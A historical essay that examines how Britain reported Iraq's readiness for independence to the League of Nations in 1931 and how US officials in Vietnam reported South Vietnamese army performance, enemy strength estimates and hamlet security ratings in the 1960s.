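Humphrys stressed that only 100 of the 756 officials were neither Kurds nor competent in Kurdish, so 87% were suitable by that measure. But the Kurds he met had asked for the great majority of officials to be Kurds, and only 44% were. In Kirkuk the figure was 18%. Humphrys had a case for his measure, since the government regarded language as a more important test than race, and 106 of the non-Kurds in Kirkuk were Turcomans, whom an earlier prime minister had promised to employ. His emphasis was selective, but the Commission could correct for it because he also supplied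 all the numbers needed to work out the less flattering percentage.

The Assyrian complaints were harder to assess from Geneva. They came with a petition from Captain Hormuzd Rassam and others from Chaldean Christians and Yezidis, a religious minority. Humphrys blamed Rassam and an associate named Cope for stirring up fears that had not existed before, and said he had fully approved of Iraq's deportation of Cope in April. He thought the Assyrians no longer had "any real cause for complaint", and dismissed their patriarch, who wanted autonomy for them, as an impressionable youth.

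In May 1931, with Humphrys's agreement, Iraqi police arrested fifteen people on suspicion of uniting the minorities against the state. One was Tawfiq Wahbi, who had petitioned the League about the Kurds. The government's lawyers found too little evidence to prosecute, and by 30 May all fifteen were free. The hearings in Geneva began less than three weeks later. The arrests gave other potential petitioners reason to hesitate, and petitions were the Commission's main source of views other than Britain's.

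Pierre Orts, the Belgian member who examined Rassam's petition, argued that people living among the Muslim majority would not take this risk unless they felt in grave danger, and that a fear shared by so many communities could not be unfounded. The second claim goes too far, because a rumour can frighten several communities at once. Humphrys had learned in Mosul that Christians and Muslims were both afraid of a massacre, and he was certain that neither group had reason to be. Orts then asked why two agitators had found it so easy to alarm people who were supposedly living in peace. Humphrys replied that the agitators had misled people about the new treaty with Britain. The treaty contained no safeguards for minorities, which the League was to obtain separately.

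### The hearings of June 1931

The Commission met without the British on the morning of 18 June. Orts granted that Iraq had acquired the institutions of a modern state in barely ten years, which he found surprising. But he compared them to a façade and wanted to know whether the building had solid foundations or stood only because Britain supported it.

The members disagreed about whether they could answer this. Daniel Van Rees, from the Netherlands, thought they could not, because they had only the information Britain supplied. He thought the most they could properly say was that they had found no sufficiently serious objection. William Rappard, from Switzerland, replied that members who denied any responsibility were admitting that their work was useless, and that giving no opinion would be "tantamount to suicide" for the Commission. Orts proposed that the Commission should judge the constitution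 and administration for itself and rely on Britain's word for the public spirit that made them work.

Lord Lugard, the Commission's British member and a former colonial governor, wanted to settle the conditions for ending any mandate before discussing Iraq. The Commission was still debating these conditions at the same session. No mandate had ended before, so the Commission had no precedent.

Humphrys used this gap when he appeared that afternoon. He asked what test the Commission meant to apply, and argued that the Covenant required only that a state be able to stand alone. He said nobody would ban a light aeroplane from flying because a three-engined one was faster. He added that Iraq's administration was imperfect and might always be, but so were those of many other countries.

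This was a reasonable argument about where to set the standard, and Orts accepted it. It did not show that Iraq met even the lower standard, because nobody had yet seen Iraq without British support. The best evidence was a recent six-month campaign against the Kurdish rebel Shaikh Mahmud, who had surrendered in May. Humphrys reported that the Iraqi army had conducted the ground operations itself, and that he had received no complaints about its conduct. But the Royal Air Force and Persian troops across the border had helped, and a British adviser had accompanied each column. When the Japanese member, Sakenobe, asked whether the army was fit to defend the country, the chairman asked him to wait until November for an answer.

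On the second day the Commission turned to a court case that had worried it for some time. A Baghdad court had voted two to one, over the objection of its British president, to deprive members of the Bahai faith of a house. Britain agreed that this was a miscarriage of justice. Humphrys said it was the only Iraqi court decision in eleven years whose justice his government had questioned. Rappard countered that the injustice had happened while Britain was still there, and that after independence the League might never hear of a similar one.

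Rappard also asked why, if Iraq could stand alone, Britain planned to increase the number of British judges. Humphrys said the question was unfair, because foreigners were giving up special legal privileges and needed a transition period. Lugard was concerned that Britain was withdrawing the officers who had kept the High Commissioner informed about the frontier districts. In future the British ambassador might not know whether unrest there came from rebels or from misgovernment.

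That afternoon, Orts asked his prepared question, which was whether Britain guaranteed that political morality in Iraq had progressed as fast as the institutions, especially in the treatment of minorities. Humphrys answered that in thirty years' experience of Muslim countries he had never found such tolerance of other races and religions. If Iraq proved unworthy, he said, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government", which would not try to transfer it to the Commission. Orts said he was completely satisfied.

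Rappard found Humphrys obviously sincere but his reasons weak. Humphrys had pointed out that Iraq's communities had lived together for centuries, but Rappard wondered whether this would survive the rise of Arab nationalism. Humphrys had also expected Iraq's rulers to sympathise with minorities because they had been one themselves under the Turks. Rappard thought the history of the Balkans suggested otherwise. He also thought the Assyrian refugees who, according to Humphrys, kept arriving might be coming for British protection rather than Iraqi tolerance.

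The pledge of responsibility gave the Commission no new information about Iraq. It might have been informative if Britain had stood to lose something by being wrong, because a government that doubted its own forecast would then have hesitated to make the pledge. But Humphrys named no penalty and promised no remedy, and the minorities in northern Iraq had the most to lose from a mistake.

Before the hearing closed, Humphrys argued against a proposal for the League to keep a representative in Iraq to watch over the minorities. He said that the Iraqi government would see this as an insult to its sovereignty and that the representative would depend on unreliable local interpreters. Lugard had already doubted that a representative could learn much without officials on the frontiers. But a resident observer would have given the League some information of its own, and Britain was asking it to do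 without one just as British supervision ended.

The Commission gave its opinion that autumn, approving independence subject to effective protection for the minorities, according to the JTA news agency report *Iraq Independence Approved by League of Nations Mandates Commission*. The protection consisted largely of promises that Iraq would make on joining the League.

### What Britain stood to gain

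Pedersen argues that by coming to terms with Iraq's nationalist elite, Britain kept the military rights and control of crucial economic concessions it most wanted, and escaped the League's irritating scrutiny. A 1930 treaty let the Royal Air Force stay for 25 years while ending Britain's responsibility for internal order. It was to take effect when Iraq joined the League, so Britain needed the Commission to find Iraq fit for independence. History Today's *Creating Iraq’s Military State* likewise describes a country that remained dependent on Britain after independence.

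Britain also wanted to save money. In 1921, Britain and Iraq planned an Iraqi army of 15,000 men, with British forces shrinking as it grew. By 1931 the army had only about 10,000 men, and Humphrys said this was because parliament preferred to spend money on roads. Oil revenue was beginning to help. In May 1931 the Iraq Petroleum Company, in which British firms held large shares, made the first of its new annual payments of at least £400,000, and the cabinet approved another battalion. Humphrys praised the oil agreement as a great service to Iraqis. The agreement also gave British investors a reason to want a stable and solvent Iraqi government, whoever supervised it.

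These interests gave Britain a motive to exaggerate, but they do not show that it did so knowingly. Private papers are better evidence of what officials believed. Sir Henry Dobbs, High Commissioner until 1929, had written to London that he hoped Iraq would get along in a corrupt and inefficient way, rather better than under Turkish rule. This is far less flattering than the Special Report. But a corrupt and inefficient country can still stand alone, so an official could share Dobbs's opinion and honestly support the case that Humphrys made in Geneva. The private and public accounts differ mainly in how much of that opinion Britain let the Commission hear.

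Iraqis were also demanding independence. According to Humphrys, nobody in the Iraqi parliament would utter the word "mandate". Rappard counted four stages of British withdrawal since 1922, which looked to him like a rearguard action. Humphrys denied this, and asked how Iraqi officials could have learned to govern if Britain had kept tight control to the end. Refusing independence in 1932 would have meant overriding Iraq's politicians to enforce a standard that nobody had agreed on. A British official might have thought Iraq would fail any demanding test of readiness and still believed that leaving was the best choice. But the politicians who wanted Britain to leave did not speak for all Kurds and Assyrians, and their demand was not evidence that the minorities would be safe.

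### Simele

In the summer of 1933, less than a year after Iraq joined the League, armed Assyrians returning to Iraq from Syria fought Iraqi troops. The army then attacked Assyrian civilians in northern Iraq. In August soldiers killed several hundred unarmed people in and around the village of Simele. Estimates of the total dead range from about 600 (British) to 3,000 (Assyrian).

The massacre proved Britain's assurance about tolerance wrong. It also showed that the petitioners' fears were more justified than Humphrys had acknowledged, and that he had read too much into the army's restraint in 1931. This judgment relies less on hindsight than many do, because Orts and Rappard had raised the danger two years earlier and Rappard had explained why Humphrys's reasons were weak.

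The Simele massacre does not prove that Humphrys lied, and Rappard, his most persistent questioner, believed that he was sincere. The massacre also does not show that every claim in the Special Report was false, since an army can become more efficient and use its efficiency against civilians. The border fighting was a new event, and different decisions by Iraqi or Assyrian leaders that summer might have prevented the killing. Even a reasonable forecast can be wrong, but Humphrys had not presented his as a probability, and had told Orts that the harm done by the agitators was "certainly not irreparable".

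The Commission took up Britain's report for 1931 on 5 November 1932, a month after Iraq had joined the League, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-Second Session* (1932). The report for Britain's final nine months in charge was on the agenda in October 1933, two months after the Simele massacre. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-Fourth Session* (1933) list it under the question of whether the Commission should examine it.

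## The South Vietnamese army and the count of enemy forces, 1962–1967

The United States had plenty of observers in South Vietnam, whereas the League of Nations had nobody in Iraq to check what Britain told it. By mid-1962, more than 10,000 American military personnel were in South Vietnam, including advisers who went into the field with South Vietnamese units. They were helping President Ngo Dinh Diem's army fight the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. Senior officials in Washington could therefore have known a good deal about that army's weaknesses, but they continued to expect an early victory.

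General Paul Harkins led the US Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV). At a conference in July 1962, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked him how long it would take to eliminate the Viet Cong as a significant force. Harkins said about a year after South Vietnamese forces were fully operational and pressing the enemy everywhere. McNamara allowed three years to be safe, and officials began planning a withdrawal on that basis. In May 1963 Harkins told another conference that the Viet Cong's back would be broken within a year, according to a participant cited by Harold Ford in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. His earlier forecast had not yet failed, because the year would start only when the army was ready, and he had not said when that would be.

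### Ap Bac

Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann saw the army from much closer, as the senior American adviser to its 7th Division. On 2 January 1963, the division attacked a Viet Cong force at the village of Ap Bac, south-west of Saigon. The division had artillery, armoured vehicles and helicopters. It outnumbered the enemy by four to one according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the battle, and by ten to one according to advisers who spoke to the news agency UPI. Those advisers put the defenders at about 200. A military account on The Virtual Wall, an online memorial, lists three main-force companies and several local guerrilla units, a different force from the one army intelligence had expected.

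The guerrillas shot down five American helicopters, killed three Americans and escaped. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Battle Of Ap Bac* gives South Vietnamese losses as 63 killed and 100 wounded.

Neil Sheehan's UPI report *Vietnamese Ignored U.S. Battle Order* (1963) brought the advisers' version to the American public within days. An infantry battalion less than a mile from the village had refused to advance. Its commander was dead and no other officer would take over. The captain of an armoured company had refused for 70 minutes to cross a canal and rescue the helicopter crews. A paratroop battalion had then landed on the wrong side of the village, so most of the guerrillas could leave during the night.

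Vann's official report of 9 January also called the operation a failure. He blamed poor training, lack of discipline, reluctance to take casualties, poor use of air superiority, and a command system that never put a Vietnamese officer above the rank of captain on the battlefield.

Some of the bad news reached senior officers without being softened. On 4 January the US Army's Pacific command told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that Ap Bac was one of the war's bloodiest battles, with some of its heaviest losses, and would raise the enemy's morale. But the Joint Chiefs' staff had written President Kennedy a milder memorandum, which the Pentagon forwarded on 3 January. The staff wrote that the press had distorted both the importance of the action and the damage. They also wrote that the troops were still in contact with the enemy, when in fact most of the guerrillas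 had gone. That may have been an honest mistake, since the battle was only a day old.

Sheehan's article worried Kennedy when he saw it on 7 January, so officials sent him a report Harkins had written three days earlier. Harkins admitted that the South Vietnamese had made errors but described them largely as errors of courage rather than cowardice. His example was the bravery of the helicopter crews who went back for their comrades, but those crews were American, so their courage was no evidence about the army he was training. He also considered the battle a victory because his side had taken the objective. It ended up holding the village but had failed to destroy a much smaller enemy force.

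Harkins then said in a public statement that anyone who criticised how well South Vietnam's forces fought did its brave soldiers a disservice. Realtime1960s' *Gen Harkins Defends South Vietnamese Troops*, which reproduces a news report from the time, notes that many advisers did not think the soldiers' courage was the problem. Most of Vann's criticisms concerned training and command, so praise for the troops did not answer them.

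Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, made a better argument when he told the Joint Chiefs that reporters covered the defeat but neglected South Vietnamese victories, which were becoming more frequent. Ap Bac was a single battle, and it followed some real successes in late 1962, when American helicopters and better weapons had helped the army. Sheehan's press reporting also adds little to Vann's account, because both men relied on the same group of advisers. Those advisers had advised on the plan, so they had a reason to blame the Vietnamese for its failure. A captured Viet Cong assessment is more useful because it did not draw on Vann's account. It attributed the Viet Cong's success to preparation, motivation and discipline, although the Viet Cong had reason to flatter themselves.

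Harkins was probably sincere, since he was about as optimistic in confidence to Kennedy and McNamara as he was in public.

### An estimate rewritten

The Joint Chiefs sent a team under the army's chief of staff, General Earle Wheeler, to look into the conflicting reports. The team concluded that "the principal ingredients for eventual success" were in place. Meanwhile, analysts in Washington were finishing a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. In their draft of February 1963, they found a lack of "aggressive and firm leadership at all levels of command" in the South Vietnamese forces. The director of the CIA, John McCone, rejected the draft and told the analysts to consult "the people who know Vietnam best", among them Harkins, Felt and Wheeler. These officials ran or supported the programme being assessed, and all of them thought the draft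 too gloomy.

Wheeler objected to a passage about soldiers mistreating villagers, because neither he nor Harkins had received such reports. George Carver, one of the CIA analysts, replied that military intelligence staff had heard of such mistreatment from practically every returning mid-ranking officer they interviewed, but that MACV seldom mentioned it in official correspondence. If Carver was right, the lack of reports did not show that mistreatment was rare, because the reporting chain usually left it out. Major General Victor Krulak, the Pentagon's counter-insurgency specialist, did not doubt that the abuses happened but thought young American officers made too much of them.

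The final version appeared on 17 April and began with the judgement that communist progress "has been blunted and that the situation is improving". In May, riots against Diem's government broke out in Hue, and in November Diem was killed in a coup that Washington had sanctioned. McCone concluded in December that the statistics the US mission had passed on from South Vietnamese officials were "grossly in error". He apologised to his chief estimator and promised not to impose such judgements again.

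For part of this period, Ford headed the staff that produced the draft, so he has an interest in vindicating it. But both texts survive, so the evidence for the change in wording does not depend on his memory. McCone's motive is less clear. He had been pessimistic about Vietnam the previous summer. Then his analysts wrongly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, which gave him an honest reason to distrust them.

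Ford also describes how the information changed before it reached Washington. Supervisors overrode unfavourable reports, sometimes passed intelligence through the operations staff before sending it on, and told dissenting junior officers to "get on the team". Field commanders feared that evidence of South Vietnamese failings would make them look like poor trainers. In early 1963 McNamara ordered MACV to send only finished intelligence reports. Pentagon analysts complained that MACV's conclusions were becoming "unassailable", because nobody in Washington could see the facts behind them.

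### How many Viet Cong?

American infantry began arriving in large numbers in March 1965, under Harkins's successor, General William Westmoreland. His strategy was attrition, which meant killing or capturing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. In mid-1967 MACV predicted that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements, a point known as the "crossover". To show progress towards it, MACV needed its count of enemy forces to fall.

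That total also affected how long the war seemed likely to last. If 2,000 enemy men were being killed a week, near the top of the range that American officials gave in the spring of 1967, the enemy would lose 104,000 a year. That would be about a third of a force of 300,000 but only about a fifth of a force of 500,000.

MACV's list of enemy forces, known as the *order of battle*, included regular troops, the administrative units that supplied them, the political cadre who ran the Viet Cong's shadow administration, and a group MACV called "irregulars". The irregulars were guerrillas, self-defence forces (a part-time militia in Viet Cong villages), and secret self-defence forces, who operated in areas the government controlled.

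In May 1967 MACV's total for enemy forces was 292,000. Its figure for irregulars was especially weak. American intelligence had estimated about 100,000 irregulars in early 1962, which one of the analysts responsible later called a "guesstimate". According to Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, nobody did any research on their number for the next four and a half years. By 1967 the recorded figure was 112,760, and it had not changed during a year and a half of heavy fighting.

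After working through captured Viet Cong documents, Adams concluded in December 1966 that the enemy had 600,000 people in all. Other CIA analysts thought this too high but agreed that MACV's total was far too low, and in May 1967 the agency told the State Department that the real number was probably around 500,000. MACV's own staff had also found evidence that its total was too low. An unpublished MACV study counted 198,000 irregulars.

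General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, wrote in a cable of 20 August 1967 that including the militia at the new estimates would bring the order of battle to between 420,000 and 431,000, while the figure given to the press was about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. He wanted the intelligence agencies to leave the militia out of their forthcoming estimate.

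Abrams was right that the higher number would not mean the enemy had grown, because analysts would only be counting people they had missed before. MACV could have revised its earlier totals as well, but that would have revealed how low they had been.

### SNIE 14.3-67

In September 1967 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, sent Carver to Saigon to get one agreed figure for enemy forces. Carver soon cabled that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders" to keep the total below 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme and its new monthly hamlet ratings, lectured Carver for an hour on the need to protect the image of progress. After three days of argument Carver gave in. The compromise put enemy forces at 249,000, listed 85,000 political cadre separately and gave no number for the militia.

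Some participants say that Helms ordered Carver to settle. Carver denied it. Helms did not remember doing so, but said Carver already knew that Helms wanted agreement and did not much care what the figures were. Helms was in a dispute with the military over the bombing of North Vietnam at the time and may not have wanted a second one. The CIA, which was supposed to check MACV's numbers, therefore had its own reasons to accept them.

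The agencies issued the final estimate, SNIE 14.3-67, *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam*, on 13 November 1967. The militia figures in this table come from a MACV draft of September 1967, which Adams cited in an internal memorandum.

| Category | Number | Part of the "Military Force"? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular forces | 118,000 | Yes |
| Administrative service units | at least 35,000–40,000 | Yes |
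| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | Yes |
| **"Military Force" in the estimate** | **at least 223,000–248,000** | |
| Political cadre | 75,000–85,000 | No |
| Self-defence forces | about 100,000 (no figure in the estimate) | No |
| Secret self-defence forces | about 20,000 (no figure in the estimate) | No |

Adding the last three rows, without changing the estimate for any category, gives a total of 418,000 to 453,000. The agencies did say in the text that the whole organisation was considerably larger than the military force, but they put the lower numbers in the conclusions, where busy officials would see them. That summer, in *SNIE 14.3-1-67*, they had described self-defence forces and political cadre as parts of the communist organisation and promised to publish figures for both in SNIE 14.3-67, but they gave none there for the self-defence forces.

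The change of categories had its greatest effect on the public figures. MACV's draft of September 1967 listed 65,000 guerrillas and 120,000 militia. Together these made 185,000 irregulars, about 72,000 more than the 112,760 in its existing count. If MACV had kept its old categories and changed nothing else, its total would have risen from 285,000 to about 357,000. Instead, it removed the militia and announced, over the CIA's objections, that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000. One CIA officer had called an earlier draft of this announcement "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village".

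Adams also disputed some of the remaining numbers. In *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), he cited captured documents that put guerrilla strength at 170,000 or more in early 1966. A fall to between 70,000 and 90,000 would mean that the Viet Cong had lost 47% to 59% of their guerrillas, while the population under their control had shrunk by only 31%. He thought the upper limit should be at least 120,000. This argument depends on the Viet Cong's own records, and Adams admitted that some of their officials probably inflated their strength to impress their superiors. He thought the exaggeration was small but could not measure it. He also wrote that he had helped persuade MACV to raise its guerrilla figure from 65,000, so MACV was willing to change the figure for a single category as long as the total stayed low enough.

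At the same time, in the autumn of 1967, the White House organised a publicity campaign of optimistic statements about the war, as President Johnson faced growing opposition to it and an election in 1968. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that he was "absolutely certain" the enemy was losing and that its forces were steadily declining. He had asked for more troops that summer, and Komer argued that higher enemy figures would cause MACV political problems just when it was making the request. A general who wants reinforcements would normally gain by making the enemy look strong, but after two years of escalation, a larger enemy could make it look as though the troops already there had achieved little.

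### Deception or disagreement

Adams complained formally to the CIA's inspector general in 1968 and eventually accused officials of fabricating intelligence, according to a later CIA account of the dispute. In 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary that accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to understate enemy strength. Westmoreland sued for libel, and the trial opened in 1984. The two sides settled in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. The political scientist James Wirtz raised the central question in the title of his 1991 article, "Intelligence to Please?"

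The case for MACV is that militia are different from soldiers. Komer called the militia "low-grade" and part-time. MACV's officers said that they had little reliable information about the militia and that it contributed little to the war effort. R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis, defended the compromise on similar grounds. He thought it would have been dishonest to insist on a higher total based on "spongy" evidence. A total that included 120,000 part-time villagers would have misled someone who wanted to know how many battalions could attack a city.

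But attrition was supposed to wear down the whole organisation, including the militia. In October or soon after, Carver himself told the Pentagon that the Viet Cong often gave irregulars combat tasks. The distinction between militia and soldiers also doesn't justify the announced drop. If the militia were not real fighters in November 1967, they were not real fighters when MACV included them in its earlier totals. If MACV had included them in both figures or left them out of both, it could not have reported the same fall.

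The evidence about what individuals believed varies in quality. George Allen, a CIA analyst on Adams's side, recalled Colonel Gaines Hawkins, the head of MACV's order-of-battle section, telling him in July 1967 that he too thought the total was about 500,000 but had to stay under 300,000. Allen also said that Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended MACV's figure in Saigon, admitted years later that he had never believed it. Both accounts are weaker evidence because they are an opponent's memories of private conversations. However, Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, MACV's former intelligence chief, both testified at the trial that the ceiling was political and the true number almost certainly much higher. Officers in their position had little to gain from saying so. The cables of 1967 are stronger evidence still, since Abrams and Carver wrote them before anyone knew how the war would go.

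At the end of January 1968, the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked throughout South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Critics of MACV took the scale of the attacks as proof that it had undercounted the enemy. Carver thought the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks showed that the agreed figures were "essentially in the right ball park". Neither argument establishes how many militia there were, because most of them could have stayed in their villages throughout the offensive.

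The cables show that MACV's leaders kept the militia out of the total at least partly because of how they expected the press to react. The cables do not establish that these officers privately considered the militia important, and several may have thought they were preventing a misunderstanding. Hawkins, however, defended a total he believed was wrong, by his own account.

MACV probably did not fool the president either. McNamara distrusted its figures enough to ask the CIA for independent ones in April 1967. In October, Ellsworth Bunker, the US ambassador in Saigon, warned the White House in a restricted cable that the effect of leaked statistics showing the enemy stronger than ever would be "devastating". Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate. White House officials knew that the count was in dispute, while Congress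 and the public heard that enemy strength had fallen by 43,000.

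## The monthly rating of hamlets in South Vietnam, 1967–1973

While MACV and the CIA argued over how many people were fighting for the Viet Cong, American officials were trying to measure how many South Vietnamese lived beyond the guerrillas' reach. They called bringing the countryside under the Saigon government's control and keeping it there *pacification*. In February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave Westmoreland his objectives for the year. Increasing the share of the population living in secure areas ranked high among them, according to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress. At the time, no one had a dependable way to measure that share.

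The existing reports were easy to misread. *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972) quotes an American official who watched the South Vietnamese army move a regiment from district to district, staying a few weeks in each. Communist attacks declined wherever the regiment went, so officials marked the area as more secure on their map. When the regiment left, the attacks resumed.

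In October 1966 McNamara asked Helms at the CIA to devise something better. The first proposal asked the American military adviser in each district to answer 191 questions about every hamlet. A hamlet was a small settlement, and several made up a village. An average district had about 50 hamlets, so its adviser would have had to answer more than 9,500 questions. Officials in Saigon thought this unmanageable and helped simplify the form. The Hamlet Evaluation System began operating in January 1967.

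### From one hamlet's grade to a national percentage

Each month the adviser graded every hamlet in his district on 18 indicators, except those the Viet Cong controlled, which he simply marked "VC". Half the indicators concerned security, meaning the Viet Cong's military and political activity and the strength of the hamlet's defences. The other half concerned development, which took in local government, health, schools, welfare and the economy. For each indicator he chose one of five descriptions. Those for military incidents ran roughly as follows:

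| Grade | Points | Military incidents affecting the hamlet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | None in or near the hamlet, or on the routes to it |
| B | 4 | None in the hamlet; infrequent harassment nearby |
| C | 3 | Viet Cong active in neighbouring hamlets; occasional sniping on the routes |
| D | 2 | Viet Cong active in the hamlet at night; frequent sniping on the routes |
| E | 1 | Armed Viet Cong units in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day |

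He also answered 14 multiple-choice questions about problems such as misconduct by soldiers. Staff at province headquarters reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon. There, MACV averaged the 18 grades, weighted equally, and converted the average back into a letter. An average between 2.5 and 3.5, for example, made a hamlet a C. Computers added up the results for districts, provinces and the whole country.

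Officials counted everyone living in hamlets graded A, B or C as "relatively secure". They gave the national percentage to the press, including during the publicity campaign of autumn 1967. Half of each grade came from development, although the percentage sounded like a measure of safety. If an adviser gave a hamlet a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators, it would average a C, and its people would count as relatively secure although the Viet Cong were active there at night. Cooper and colleagues report that high development scores occasionally hid bad security, and that hamlets graded C were often not secure at all.

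An adviser could therefore grade every indicator honestly and still contribute to a misleading total. Komer, the head of the pacification programme, later wrote that critics were really complaining about the use of total scores "in simplistic fashion to advance the notion of 'progress'", and conceded that they had a point.

### The Simulmatics study

In June 1967 MACV decided that someone with no stake in the system should test it. An army evaluation unit organised the study and hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research firm in Massachusetts. Pool, Fowler and colleagues reported the results in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (May 1968). The researchers had not produced the ratings, but they worked for the army, and nobody could release their report without MACV's permission.

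Teams of one Special Forces officer and one civilian analyst visited 40 districts in 18 provinces. They questioned the advisers at length and promised them anonymity. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The two groups kept apart so that local people would not connect them. The analysts then used the students' interviews to grade each hamlet three times by the official criteria, once on what the residents said, once on what the hamlet chief said, and once on their own judgement of both.

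This table gives the correlation between each set of grades and the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Advisers compared with | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | – | – |

The residents did not know enough about security for a separate comparison. Their overall grades were within one letter of the adviser's in 68.9% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 66.8%. Advisers agreed more closely with hamlet chiefs, but this may be partly because they repeated what chiefs had told them, since 45% of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources.

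Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the country and for areas down to the district, and reasonably reliable for security trends. They wrote in their summary that advisers were not inflating their ratings, but in the body of the report they found that advisers were more optimistic overall than the other sources. This was because the advisers were substantially more optimistic about development. On security they were no more optimistic than the other sources and perhaps slightly gloomier.

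These statements are compatible if "inflating" means exaggerating on purpose. But officials used a hamlet's overall grade to decide whether its people were secure, and generous development grades raised that grade. The national percentage of people counted as secure could therefore be too high even if advisers judged security correctly.

### Seven high and one low

The researchers also compared each adviser's average for his district with the analysts' average, and counted the two as agreeing if they were within one letter grade.

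| Districts | Number | Adviser higher | Agreed | Adviser lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 7 | 20 | 1 |
| Civilian adviser present | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| No civilian adviser | 19 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Adviser with language training | 16 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Adviser without language training | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the eight disagreements had been random errors, each would have been as likely to fall on one side as on the other. The chance that at least seven of the eight would be too high is

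(8 + 1) / 2<sup>8</sup> = 9/256, or about 3.5%.

Pool and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it uses only their counts. It is one-sided, so it covers only splits towards optimism. The chance of a split this lopsided in either direction is twice as large, about 7%. Eight cases are also very few, and if one of the seven high ratings had been low, the one-sided figure would have been 14.5%.

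The tilt is stronger among individual hamlets, where advisers rated 31 higher than the analysts did and only two lower. But one adviser rated several of these hamlets, and his habits affected all of those ratings, so the 33 errors are not independent.

The calculation also takes the analysts' grades as the standard, and those grades may have been too low. Pool and colleagues claimed to test *reliability*, or whether different observers reached the same result. They said nobody could establish *validity*, or whether the result was true, without some absolute measure of pacification. They thought the more optimistic advisers might sometimes know better, because those who drew on the most kinds of sources were also the most likely to give high ratings. Some advisers were too harsh, giving a hamlet the lowest grade for health care because no travelling medical team had visited, although a government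 clinic in the nearby district town entitled it to a higher one.

Other features of the study probably made the system look better than it was. It was too dangerous to interview people in hamlets graded E or marked "VC", so the researchers tested no ratings in the worst places. They also defined agreement generously. A C from an adviser and a D from the analysts counted as agreement, although the adviser's C was enough to class the hamlet's whole population as relatively secure. Official grades put 43.5% of the hamlets in the sample at A or B and another 39.6% at C, so counting the C hamlets as secure almost doubled the total.

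Advisers were also more likely to rate a hamlet higher than the analysts did if it was large. They did so for 41% of hamlets with more than 2,500 people, compared with 21% of those with fewer than 1,000. Pool and colleagues suggested that this was because large hamlets almost always had some government activity for advisers to notice. National percentages were based on population rather than the number of hamlets, so errors in the largest hamlets would have distorted them most.

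### Ambition or ignorance

Officers who wanted promotion had a reason to report improvement, so the researchers asked about this directly. Everyone they interviewed at province headquarters denied using a rise or fall in the ratings to judge an adviser's performance. Most said the ratings could not reflect all the problems an adviser faced, though some considered whether he filled in the form conscientiously. Only one of the 40 advisers said his ratings were affected by how he expected his superior to react to them.

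These answers are weak evidence on their own, because few officers would tell an army-sponsored team that they shaded reports or rewarded others for doing so. But other findings make them more plausible. Only four of the 18 provinces put definite emphasis on the report with their advisers, and few spent much time reviewing it, so an adviser who inflated his grades in 1967 might have gone unnoticed.

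The split by language also fits ignorance better than ambition as an explanation for the high ratings. Officers who had learned Vietnamese presumably wanted promotion as much as those who had not, yet only one of the 16 who had learned it rated his district too high by the analysts' standard, compared with six of the 12 who had not. If the seven high ratings had fallen on the 28 districts at random, the chance of six or more landing among those 12 would be about 1.3%, and the chance of all seven landing among the 19 districts without a civilian adviser would be about 4.3%. These figures somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because Pool and colleagues compared the ratings with about a dozen characteristics of advisers and their work, and a few such patterns will appear by chance.

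An adviser who could not talk to villagers depended on people who spoke English or on an interpreter. Three-quarters of the advisers used the South Vietnamese district chief as a source, and 70% said they had only Vietnamese sources apart from what they saw themselves. The chief was responsible for governing the district, so he had reason to describe it favourably. Only two advisers said a chief had pressed them to change a rating, and neither gave in. But a chief who supplied the information did not need to argue about the rating, because even an honest adviser would pass on any bias in it.

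Workload probably made this worse. Advisers took an average of 12.3 hours a month to compile the report, or about 15 minutes per hamlet in a district with 50. Three of the five advisers with 80 or more hamlets rated their districts higher than the analysts did, but none of the ten with fewer than 40 did. Advisers with many hamlets also visited a smaller share of them.

The absence of high ratings in the nine districts with civilians fits two explanations. A civilian colleague probably knew more about schools and local government than an infantry officer did, and the officer may also have feared that another American would notice an implausible grade.

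One of the 11 advisers who had spent three months or less in their districts gave higher ratings than the analysts, compared with six of the 17 who had been there longer. This pattern would be expected if advisers were seeking credit rather than making mistakes through inexperience. But with so few advisers, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Long-serving advisers may also have grown fond of the place and its people, or learned things that the students' interviews missed.

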